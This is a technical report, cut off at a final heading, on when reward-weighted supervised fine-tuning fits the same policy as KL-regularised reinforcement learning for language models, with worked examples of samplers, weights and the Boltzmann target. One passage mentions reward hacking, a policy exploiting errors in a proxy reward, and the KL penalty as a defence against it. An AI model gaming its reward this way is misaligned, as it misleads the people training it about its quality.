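# When weighted fine-tuning fits the same policy as reinforcement learning

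## Weighted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the claim that one can replace the other

Weighted supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on stored text samples and gives some samples more weight than others. Reinforcement learning trains the model on samples that it writes during training. A scoring procedure rates each sample, the training algorithm makes the highly rated ones more probable, and the updated model writes the next batch. The two methods share most of their arithmetic, but weighted fine-tuning takes less computation, and several research groups have proposed it as a substitute. Whether the substitution works depends on where the stored samples came from, which rule sets the weights, and how "reinforcement learning" is defined.

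### Policies, rewards and verifiers

A language model takes a prompt and writes a continuation, called the completion, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one of them. The probability of the whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability π(y|x) for every completion y of each prompt x. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this distribution the policy, and training the model changes it.

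A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores completion y as a response to prompt x. It can come from human judgements or, as *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes, from automatic feedback such as the result of running code. An automatic verifier is a program that computes the reward by checking the completion, for instance by comparing the last line of a mathematical solution with the known answer. Most verifiers return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With these rewards, a policy's average reward on a prompt is its pass rate, the probability that its completion passes.

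Ordinary supervised fine-tuning involves no reward. Someone supplies prompts with completions, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that it gives those completions a higher log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of π(y|x). Write q(y|x) for the sampler, the distribution that the stored completions came from. For one prompt the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

L = −Σ_y q(y|x) · log π(y|x).

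The weighted form multiplies each term by a nonnegative number w(x,y):

L = −Σ_y q(y|x) · w(x,y) · log π(y|x).

In both cases the full loss is an average over prompts, and in practice a file of sampled completions replaces the sum over y. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning. Setting the weight to 1 for passes and 0 for failures has the same effect as deleting the failures from the file. Other schemes use the reward itself, or an exponential of it, as the weight. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the loss in this general form in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, but they treat it only as a template because the policy that training fits depends on the product of q and w.

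### The online loop and its cost

Reinforcement learning for language models is less exotic than its name. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the popular algorithms down to four steps: sample some prompts, have the model generate responses, have an external source label the responses good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the result. Then the cycle starts again with the updated model. The fine-tuning step moves the parameters along

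(1/M) · Σ_i Z_i · ∇log π(y_i|x),

where y_1 to y_M are the sampled completions and ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. This is a weighted supervised update with weights Z_i. If Z_i is the 0/1 reward, the algorithm is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. If Z_i is the reward minus the average reward of the completions sampled for the same prompt, divided by their standard deviation, it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common choice for training on verifiable problems.

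A single step of the online loop is therefore a step of weighted fine-tuning, but the completions must come from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so the trainer then discards the old completions and generates new ones.

Generation is slow because tokens come out one after another. Completions also vary a good deal in length, so in a synchronous system the whole batch waits for the longest, including any time spent waiting for tools. If every completion in a GRPO group gets the same reward, all the weights are zero and the work of generating that group is wasted. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, put generation at between half and over nine tenths of the time of a training step, depending on the workload. One remedy is to let generation run ahead on a slightly outdated copy of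 the model, which saves waiting time but means training on completions from a policy a few updates old.

Static training is the extreme form of that remedy. The model generates completions once, before optimisation starts, and the verifier scores them once. Supervised fine-tuning then makes any number of passes through the file, using software that laboratories already have. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) uses the simplest version, with a single round of generating, filtering by the verifier and fine-tuning, and classes it as a form of offline reinforcement learning. If static training reached the same policy as the reinforcement learning loop, there would be little reason to run the loop.

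### Two objectives under one name

"The same policy as the loop" is ambiguous because two objectives are common in reinforcement learning on language models, and each has a different best policy.

The plain objective is expected reward, Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x,y), averaged over prompts. With a 0/1 verifier, this is the average pass rate. Any policy that puts all its probability on correct completions is then optimal, however it divides that probability among them. A policy that gives the same correct proof every time scores as well as one that gives twenty different correct proofs.

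The KL-regularised objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Suppose a prompt has two possible completions, A and B. A fixed distribution gives each a probability of 0.5, and the model in training gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The forward KL, with the fixed distribution first, is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 in natural logarithms. The reverse KL, with the model first, is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the model's probability for B falls to 0.001, the forward KL rises to 2.76, and it grows without limit as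 that probability approaches zero. The reverse KL rises only to 0.69 and can never exceed log 2, about 0.693.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from the data distribution to the model. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the standard reason, which is that the expected loss equals this KL plus the entropy of the data distribution, which training cannot change. The loss is therefore high when the model makes a stored completion very improbable. The penalty in reinforcement learning is the reverse KL, D(π‖π_ref). As *ARMOR* (2026) points out, this penalises a policy for writing things the reference would rarely write, but not for dropping things the reference would have covered.

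The KL-regularised objective is then

Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · D(π‖π_ref),

where the temperature β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Shu and colleagues give a small example that separates it from the plain objective. Let one completion be correct (reward 1) and the other wrong (reward 0), and let the reference policy give each a probability of 1/2. Call the trained policy's probability of the correct completion p. Under the plain objective the best p is 1. Under the KL-regularised objective the quantity to maximise is

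p − β·[p·log(2p) + (1−p)·log(2(1−p))],

whose derivative is 1 − β·log(p/(1−p)). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1−p) = exp(1/β). For β = 1 the best p is about 0.73, for β = 0.5 it is 0.88, and for β = 0.1 it is above 0.9999.

In this example, the distinction hardly matters at a low temperature but matters a lot at β = 1. There, the best policy scores 0.62 under this objective and the untrained reference scores 0.50. The policy that always answers correctly scores 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, which is worse than the untrained reference.

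That looks counterproductive if the verifier is trustworthy. The penalty makes more sense where the reward is only a proxy for what the trainer wants, since a policy far from the reference has more room to exploit the proxy's errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as the most common defence against such exploitation, but notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. The penalty also determines how the policy divides probability among correct completions, which the plain objective leaves open. With a 0/1 reward, the KL-regularised optimum keeps them in the same proportions as the reference, so in principle it preserves variety. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) makes this point but notes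 that models trained this way do lose variety, so a training run does not necessarily reach the optimum of its objective.

### Using samples from the wrong policy

Static training always uses samples from a policy other than its target policy. Importance sampling corrects for this difference. The average of any quantity under a policy π equals its average under another distribution q when each sample is weighted by π(y|x)/q(y|x), provided that q gives some probability to everything π can produce.

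Suppose the sampler writes the correct completion with probability 0.1 and the wrong one with probability 0.9, and we want to estimate how often a policy with those probabilities reversed would be correct. Each sample's weight is its probability under that policy divided by its probability under the sampler, so a correct sample gets 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a wrong one gets 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. A typical set of 100 samples has 10 correct and 90 wrong. After weighting, the correct ones count for 90 and the wrong ones for 10, so the weighted share of correct completions is 0.9, which matches the second policy's probability even though all the samples came from the sampler.

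The estimate is unreliable when the file is small. A file of 10 samples has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of containing no correct completion, and the weighted share is then zero whatever the weights. Even if the file contains a correct completion, that single sample counts as much as 81 wrong ones, and the estimate depends on whether there is one such sample or two.

Online methods use the same ratio when the mismatch is smaller. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the batch. These two distributions are close, so the ratios stay near 1, whereas in static training the distributions may be far apart.

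### What "equivalent" can mean

Papers that call weighted fine-tuning equivalent to reinforcement learning have made at least three different claims: that the two have the same optimum, the same gradient at the current policy, or similar benchmark scores.

Two methods have the same optimum if they end at the same policy, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent it. Fan asserts that KL-regularised reinforcement learning and one form of weighted fine-tuning are equivalent in this sense, but adds that this does not imply that practical algorithms reach the optimum. Shu and colleagues set the same standard for a static replacement and call an objective that meets it *faithful*. This report uses the word in that sense, always relative to a stated objective. In the example with two completions, weighting samples from the reference by their 0/1 reward fits the policy p = 1,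 which is faithful to plain expected reward but, at β = 1, badly unfaithful to the KL-regularised objective.

It is easier to prove that the two methods have the same gradient than that they fit the same policy, but the result is much weaker. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that fine-tuning on only valid samples has the same update direction as REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards. This follows almost immediately from the formula for the online update, which gives failed samples zero weight. But the proof applies to samples from the current policy, and they need importance weights to include samples from earlier models.

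In the two-completion example, three objectives have the same slope in p at the reference policy, p = 0.5, but do not all lead to the same policy. Expected reward has slope 1 throughout. The static log-likelihood, weighted by reward, has slope 0.5/p, which is 1 at the reference. The KL-regularised objective with β = 1 also has slope 1 there, because the penalty is flat where the policy equals the reference. By p = 0.73 the slopes are 1, 0.68 and 0, so the KL-regularised policy stops moving while the other two objectives keep pushing p towards 1.

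Conversely, methods with the same optimum can have different gradients. Davis and Recht show that, with 0/1 rewards, fine-tuning on the correct completions from each fresh batch optimises approximately the logarithm of the pass rate, while GRPO optimises something close to the arcsine of its square root. Both functions increase with the pass rate, so a sufficiently expressive model has the same optimum under either, and under plain expected reward too. But on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, the gradient of the logarithm is 100 times that of the pass rate itself, so the logarithm gives hard prompts far more weight in training. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, finds a similar difference between two KL-regularised losses with the same target policy. Their gradients coincide when the trained policy equals the sampler and differ by a likelihood ratio elsewhere. If the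 model class cannot represent the target, the two losses can even have different minimisers.

Some gradient identities mostly restate fine-tuning in the notation of reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) derives a "formal equivalence" between ordinary supervised fine-tuning and on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the reward is 1 only for an exact copy of the demonstration and each sample is weighted by 1/π(y|x). The algebra is correct, but the reward only encodes which outputs are in the dataset, and the weight changes whenever the policy does. The identity therefore gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to maximise an independently chosen reward.

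Similar benchmark scores are the weakest form of equivalence, though they are enough for many practitioners. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on expected reward, and report that an importance-weighted variant is competitive with reinforcement-learning algorithms. Fan also finds that reward-weighted fine-tuning performs on a par with standard baselines. However, two policies with equal pass rates may differ in the variety of their answers, their distance from the reference policy, and their behaviour on prompts outside the test.

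Experience in practice also does not favour replacing reinforcement learning with weighted fine-tuning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that after ChatGPT many papers offered limited fine-tuning as an approximation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but judges that the full method has remained a core stage of training. Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, accept that online training has an advantage and try to explain why. The explanation they find best supported concerns problems where checking an answer is easier than producing one, which are the same problems for which people build verifiers.

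A static method might fall short because its target policy is wrong, or because it has too few useful samples to fit the right one. These failures are hard to distinguish with a benchmark, but we can calculate exactly whether the target is wrong. Given a reward, a reference policy and a temperature, which samplers and weights make the target policy of weighted fine-tuning equal to the reinforcement-learning optimum?

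## How the sampler and the weights together define the fitted policy

We need a formula for the policy that weighted fine-tuning fits before we can compare that policy with any optimum. Shu and colleagues derive one by rewriting the weighted loss as a KL divergence.

### Rewriting the loss

Fix a prompt x. The mean weight of a completion from the sampler is

w̄(x) = Σ_y q(y|x) · w(x,y).

Multiplying each completion's probability by its weight and dividing by this mean gives a new distribution, the induced policy:

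π̃(y|x) = q(y|x) · w(x,y) / w̄(x).

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since q · w = w̄ · π̃, the weighted loss on this prompt is

−Σ_y q(y|x) · w(x,y) · log π(y|x) = w̄(x) · [−Σ_y π̃(y|x) · log π(y|x)].

The bracket is the ordinary, unweighted fine-tuning loss for completions that come from π̃, so, like any such loss, it is a forward KL plus an entropy:

−Σ_y π̃(y|x) · log π(y|x) = D(π̃‖π) + H(π̃),

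where H(π̃) = −Σ_y π̃ · log π̃ is the entropy of the induced policy. Averaging over prompts, written E_x, gives the full loss:

L = E_x[w̄(x) · D(π̃‖π)] + E_x[w̄(x) · H(π̃)].

The entropy term depends only on the sampler and the weights, so training cannot change it as long as the weights do not depend on the model being trained. Training can reduce the other term, which is the forward KL from the induced policy to the model, multiplied by a factor for each prompt. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this term reaches zero and the model equals the induced policy on every prompt.

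The derivation requires nonnegative weights, because otherwise q · w can be negative for some completions and π̃ is not a probability distribution. It also requires the mean weight to be finite and greater than zero. Bounded rewards usually keep the mean finite, but a mean of zero is common in practice. If failures get weight 0 and no stored completion passes, the prompt adds nothing to the loss and the file defines no target for it. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 completions for each of 100 counting problems from a four-billion-parameter model and found a correct completion for only 95 of the problems.

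Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) derived the same product earlier, in *Beyond Human Data*, using expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between choosing a target distribution and fitting a model to it. Their target is the sampling model's distribution multiplied by a nonnegative function of the reward, and they fit the model by maximising a weighted log-likelihood. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distribution that maximises the weighted log-likelihood of samples from an older policy is proportional to that policy times the weight. The rewards can therefore only redistribute probability among completions that the sampler can produce, and a completion with q = 0 has zero probability in the fitted policy whatever its weight.

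### One prompt, four fitted policies

Suppose a prompt has three possible completions, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. We use exp(r/β) as the weight, which leads to the Boltzmann target when the samples come from the reference policy. With β = 0.5, the weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the induced policy's probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

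The table compares this with two other weighting rules and one other sampler.

| Sampler (A, B, C) | Weights (A, B, C) | Mean weight | Induced policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | exp(r/β): 1, 2.72, 7.39 | 2.15 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | raw reward: 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | keep r ≥ 0.5: 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | exp(r/β): 1, 2.72, 7.39 | 4.07 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.73 |

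When the samples come from the reference policy, the weighting rule alone determines whether A keeps more than a quarter of the probability or loses all of it. The threshold gives B and C equal weight, so their probabilities stay in the reference policy's ratio of 3 to 1. Weighting by raw reward gives C twice the weight of B, which changes the ratio to 3 to 2.

The sampler matters as much as the weights. Fitting with the exponential weights gives C a probability of 0.34 when the samples come from the reference model and 0.73 when they come from a model that writes C four times as often. The two runs would use the same loss function, reward and value of β, so anyone comparing only the training code would think they were the same method.

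The loss curves also would not show which model has fitted its target better, because the entropy term remains even when the fit is perfect. A model that fits its target perfectly has a loss of 2.35 with the exponential weights on reference samples and 0.17 with raw-reward weights. The second loss is lower because the weights are smaller and the target is less varied.

### Filtering and reweighting are interchangeable

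Since only the product q · w matters, many different pairs fit the same policy. Exponential weights on reference samples fit the earlier target of 0.28, 0.38, 0.34, but so do weights of 2, 2.72 and 1.85 on a sampler with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, because the products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74 in both cases. The second set of weights is the exponential weights multiplied by the importance ratio π_ref/q. In that set, completion C has the lowest weight despite having the highest reward, because the sampler produces it with probability 0.4 and the target is only 0.34. It is therefore hard to tell from the weights alone which completions a method favours.

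A trainer can also leave every weight at 1 and filter the samples instead. A typical set of 1,000 reference samples has 600 copies of A, 300 of B and 100 of C. The trainer keeps each A with probability 0.14, each B with probability 0.37 and every C. These probabilities are the exponential weights divided by the largest weight. About 81, 110 and 100 copies remain, and ordinary fine-tuning on them fits probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A threshold filter works the same way but keeps each sample with probability 0 or 1. Filtering and weighting fit the same policy given unlimited data, but the random filter in this example discards about 70% of the completions, so it gives a noisier estimate of the target than weighting all 1,000 would.

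Some methods weight individual tokens. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, derive the target distribution these methods imply at each position. For a cross-entropy loss with target Q, the gradient with respect to the logit of token k (its score before normalisation into a probability) is p_k − Q_k, where p is the model's current distribution. They therefore define the target for any other loss with gradient g_k as Q_k = p_k − g_k. If the loss multiplies the observed token's log-likelihood by a weight w between 0 and 1, this target puts w on the observed token and distributes the remaining 1 − w according to p.

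This is consistent with the identity of Shu and colleagues, in which a constant weight cancels out of the target, because the target of Xie and colleagues moves with the model. Training stops changing the model only when the model equals its target. With a single observed token and a fixed w above zero, that happens only when the token has probability 1. A smaller weight slows the approach to this end point but doesn't move it. If several tokens follow the same prefix in the data, the end point is again their frequencies multiplied by their weights.

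### Pipeline choices that change the sampler

The weights are usually computed in one line of code. The sampler depends on generation settings, cleaning scripts and the choice of model, which people often change for reasons unrelated to the target.

Decoding temperature is the most common example. β is also called a temperature, but it is a different quantity. At decoding temperature T, the software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and renormalises, so a value below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range when trainers generate completions to select the best. If A, B and C are single tokens, T = 0.7 turns the reference probabilities into 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The exponential weights then fit 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, so the best completion loses about a third of its share. In longer completions, the software applies the change at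 every token, so the effect accumulates.

Truncated sampling removes tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Singh and colleagues used k = 40 with T = 0.7. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which the surviving tokens at a given step keep their relative odds and the others drop to zero. With k = 2, the sampler's probabilities in the example become 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The policy fitted with the exponential weights then has probabilities 0.42, 0.58 and 0, so it never produces the only completion with full reward.

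Truncation also changes the odds between two whole completions that both survive it. Suppose it removes 4% of the probability at 200 positions in one long solution and at 50 positions in another, and nothing elsewhere. Renormalising multiplies each solution's probability by 1/0.96 at every such position, so the odds shift towards the first solution by a factor of (1/0.96)^150, or about 460.

Engineers who run online reinforcement learning treat this as a defect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on the model of that name, notes that truncation breaks the assumptions of importance sampling and destabilises training. DeepSeek therefore records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes the same ones from the model's distribution during training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) takes the simpler route of sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation. However, switching truncation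 off appears to lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems, sampling from the 20 most likely tokens gave an estimated validation accuracy of 23.4% after 150 million generated tokens, compared with 18.3% for the full vocabulary. They ran each setting only three times, and the results varied widely.

Removing exact duplicates from the training data changes the sampler. A typical set of 20 reference samples has 12 copies of A, 6 of B and 2 of C. Deduplication leaves one of each, which makes the sampler uniform, and the exponential weights then fit probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The effect is small for long reasoning texts, which rarely repeat word for word, but for short answers or short programs it can be larger than the effect of the weighting rule. A length limit also acts as a filter. Chaudhry scored any completion that reached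 4,352 tokens as wrong, which keeps longer solutions out of the induced policy even if their reasoning was sound.

The effect of a cap on correct answers per prompt depends on whether the file also includes incorrect ones. In a draw of 100 reference samples where B and C count as correct, a cap might keep 10 of the 40 correct answers at random. If the file holds only correct answers, B and C stay at 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and the cap changes nothing within the prompt. If the 60 copies of A also stay in the file, the exponential weights fit 0.61, 0.21 and 0.19 for A, B and C, and the cap has undone most of the weights' intended effect. A cap that keeps the shortest correct answers, or the first few distinct ones, would change the target in both cases.

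Replacing the model that writes the completions is the largest change to the sampler. With every weight at 1, the induced policy is the teacher's distribution, after any filtering. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on building reasoning datasets and found QwQ-32B a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scores lower on the target benchmarks. This is less surprising given the identity, because a benchmark score measures how much probability a teacher puts on correct answers, whereas the student also learns how the teacher divides that probability among ways of reasoning. The experiments do not establish which feature of QwQ-32B's writing helped. None of the answer filters they tried gave a significant improvement, so in their pipeline the choice of sampler mattered more than the filters' 0/1 weights. Lambert also mentions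 pipelines that pool completions from several models. The sampler is then the average of the models' distributions, in proportion to how many completions each supplied.

The effects of sampling and filtering on the fitted policy matter when the aim is a particular target, but not to a trainer who only wants a better model and measures it afterwards. Shu and colleagues therefore warn against treating sampling and filtering rules as mere efficiency measures. Some of the changes are reversible. Storing the number of copies as a weight cancels deduplication exactly, and recording each completion's probability q under the real sampler lets the trainer correct for decoding temperature or a different teacher by multiplying the completion's weight by π_ref/q. Reweighting cannot restore completions that truncation or a filter has excluded.

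### The factor on each prompt

The mean weight w̄(x) cancels out of the induced policy but remains in the loss, where it multiplies the prompt's KL term. A model that can match the induced policy on every prompt ends up with the same policy whatever the mean weights are. Real models share parameters across prompts and train for a limited number of steps, so they fit prompts with larger mean weights more closely.

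For example, a model might be trained on an easy prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 and a hard one with a pass rate of 0.1, and be too small to tell them apart. Correct answers to the easy prompt all use a shortcut, and correct answers to the hard one all need a full calculation. With weights of 1 for passes and 0 for failures, each prompt's mean weight is its pass rate, so the loss is lowest when the model uses the shortcut 90% of the time on both prompts. If the mean weights were equal, the model would use each method half the time.

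Deleting the failures from the file has the same result, but the factor is harder to notice because it appears as easy prompts filling more of the file. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard for the model, and these supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct completions, or 7%. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used dataset of generated solutions to competition problems. Problems at the highest difficulty level were the largest group in the original training set, but they account for only 10.5% of the generated solutions, and about half of these problems have none.

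Exponential weights reduce the imbalance but don't remove it. For a 0/1 reward and a pass rate of p, the mean weight over reference samples is 1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 0.5, the mean weight is 6.75 for the easy prompt and 1.64 for the hard one, a ratio of about 4 instead of 9.

Multiplying all of a prompt's weights by a positive number c(x) changes the prompt's factor but not its target. Dividing each prompt's weights by their mean under the sampler sets every factor to 1. In the three-completion example, this turns 1, 2.72 and 7.39 into 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43. Subtracting the same baseline from all of a prompt's rewards before taking the exponential also multiplies the weights by a constant. The factor can easily change by accident. If a grader gives every completion of one prompt an extra point, the target for that prompt stays the same, but at β = 0.5 the prompt counts 7.4 times as much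 in training.

Many published recipes reduce the effect of a problem's pass rate on how many solutions it contributes, which they call balancing the data. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each problem in one of their datasets and kept at most 10 correct ones. A problem with a pass rate of 0.9 would yield about 29 correct solutions and one with a pass rate of 0.1 about 3, so the cap reduces the ratio between them from 9 to roughly 3. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) describes the extreme version, which keeps one randomly chosen correct response per question so that questions the model already handles well do not fill the dataset.

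Tong and colleagues instead spent more samples on hard problems. For one dataset, they aimed for 40 correct solutions to every problem. For another, they made the number proportional to the problem's failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest. Models trained on either dataset did better on average over six mathematical benchmarks than models trained on the same number of examples, about 590,000, from the usual equal allocation of samples. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt factor, because the extra sampling also found new solutions to hard problems, which reweighting the old file could not have done.

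Online methods face the same choice. Davis and Recht, for example, compare the pass rate with its logarithm, which favours hard prompts. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO's weighting falls between the two on hard prompts but rises again on very easy ones, as the pass rate approaches 1. Static fine-tuning on correct completions can match either weighting in its first step from the sampling model. Keeping all correct completions weights prompts as the pass rate does, and keeping one per prompt weights them as the logarithm does, wherever there is a correct completion to keep.

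## When the fitted policy equals the reinforcement-learning optimum

Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, weighted fine-tuning fits the policy proportional to q · w. KL-regularised reinforcement learning also has a single optimal policy. Setting the formulas for the two policies equal gives the weights that a static method must use to match reinforcement learning.

### The Boltzmann target and the value identity

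For one prompt, define the policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all completions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann target, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Write J(π) for the KL-regularised objective on this prompt, which is the expected reward minus β · D(π‖π_ref). Substituting the expression above for the reward makes π_ref cancel:

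J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · D(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum, with a score of β · log Z(x). Any other policy scores lower by exactly β · D(π‖π*). Shu and colleagues call this the value identity, and it measures any error in the fitted policy in units of reward. Fan finds the same optimum by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, but that derivation does not show how much lower other policies score.

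The target policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two completions by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With a 0/1 verifier, the odds of passing are multiplied by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy passes 10% of the time, the target policy passes 23%, 45% and 99.96% at these values of β. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the target policy unchanged.

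An exponential is never zero, so as long as the rewards are finite, π* gives some probability to every completion the reference can generate, including bad ones. It gives zero probability to all other completions, because the penalty is infinite for any policy that can generate a completion the reference cannot.

### The matching law

The induced policy is q · w / w̄, where w̄ is the mean weight on the prompt. Setting it equal to π* and solving for the weight gives

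w(x,y) = [w̄(x)/Z(x)] · [π_ref(y|x)/q(y|x)] · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The converse also holds: weighted fine-tuning fits π* only if, for each prompt, the weights are proportional to (π_ref/q) · exp(r/β). Shu and colleagues call this condition a target matching law. The factor w̄(x)/Z(x) is the same for every completion of a prompt, so it does not affect the target. An exact match also requires a sampler that can produce every completion the reference policy can produce.

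When the samples come from the reference policy, the ratio π_ref/q is 1 and the weight is exp(r/β). Fan derives this case and states that the samples must follow the reference policy, but then lists logged data as a possible source. Logged data qualify only if the reference model generated them with the same decoding settings.

This condition is easy to break even when the weighting formula stays the same. Suppose a laboratory generates a file with one checkpoint of its model, trains on it, and then starts a second stage from the new checkpoint, which also becomes the reference. If it reuses the old file, the samples come from the old checkpoint but the reference is the new one, so exp(r/β) is no longer the right weight. It must be multiplied by the ratio of the new checkpoint's probability to the old one's. That ratio is a product of one factor per token, so small differences compound. If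 the new checkpoint's log-probability is higher by an average of 0.005 per token, the weight of a 2,000-token solution should be about 22,000 times larger.

Weighted likelihood needs the correction because it otherwise gives a completion more probability the more often it appears in the data. Zhang avoids the correction by fitting the same target with a least-squares loss. The formula for π* implies one equation for each completion, β · log(π/π_ref) = r − β · log Z, and Zhang trains the model to satisfy these equations. In the three-completion example, with β = 0.5, the equation for C is 0.5 · log(π(C)/0.1) = 1 − 0.384, which gives π(C) = 0.34 whether C makes up a tenth of the file or nine tenths. Any sampler that covers the reference leads to the same policy, without importance weights. However, the trainer must know Z or estimate it from several completions of the same prompt. If each prompt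 has only one completion and the trainer fits Z freely, some value of Z satisfies the equation for any policy, so the model learns nothing. The matching law is therefore a limit on weighted likelihood, not on static data in general.

### What a mismatch costs

The value identity gives the loss in value from each wrong choice in the three-completion example, where the reference policy's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and β = 0.5. The last row uses the sampler that produces C four times as often as the reference policy does, without correcting the weights exp(r/β).

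| Policy | A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from π_ref | J | Loss against π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reference | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Boltzmann target π* | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Raw-reward weights | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Filter, keep r ≥ 0.5 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Uncorrected sampler | 0.07, 0.20, 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

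More data or longer training would not reduce these losses, because they come from the target policy rather than from errors in fitting it. All three mismatched policies also score below the untrained reference on the KL-regularised objective.

The same three policies earn a higher expected reward than π*. They earn 0.70, 0.63 and 0.83, while the faithful policy earns 0.53. A benchmark that measures only the pass rate would therefore rank the faithful policy last among the trained ones.

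The mismatched policies earn more reward because they move further from the reference, so a fairer comparison holds the KL from the reference fixed. At any given KL, no policy earns more than the Boltzmann policy, because the penalty is the same for both and the Boltzmann policy maximizes reward minus penalty for its own β. At the raw-reward policy's KL, the Boltzmann policy has a β of about 0.27 and earns 0.77 instead of 0.70. At the filtered policy's KL, it earns 0.76 instead of 0.63. The uncorrected sampler is nearly optimal for its KL, since it and the corresponding Boltzmann policy both earn 0.83. Its error is therefore nearly the same as lowering β from 0.5 to 0.23.

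With a 0/1 verifier, raw-reward weighting and filtering both fit the reference policy restricted to its passes. Since π* keeps those passes in the same proportions, the loss depends only on how often π* passes. It is β · log(1/π*(pass)), which Shu and colleagues derive for a case with two completions. If the reference has a pass rate of p, this equals

β · log(1 + ((1−p)/p) · exp(−1/β)).

If the reference solves a prompt with probability p = 0.1, the loss from filtering is 0.40 at β = 0.5 but only 0.00004 at β = 0.1. Even at p = 0.001, the loss is about 0.004 at β = 0.1. Anyone who has a 0/1 verifier and wants a low-temperature optimum can therefore filter and lose very little, at least in terms of the target policy.

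### The reward that a weighting implies

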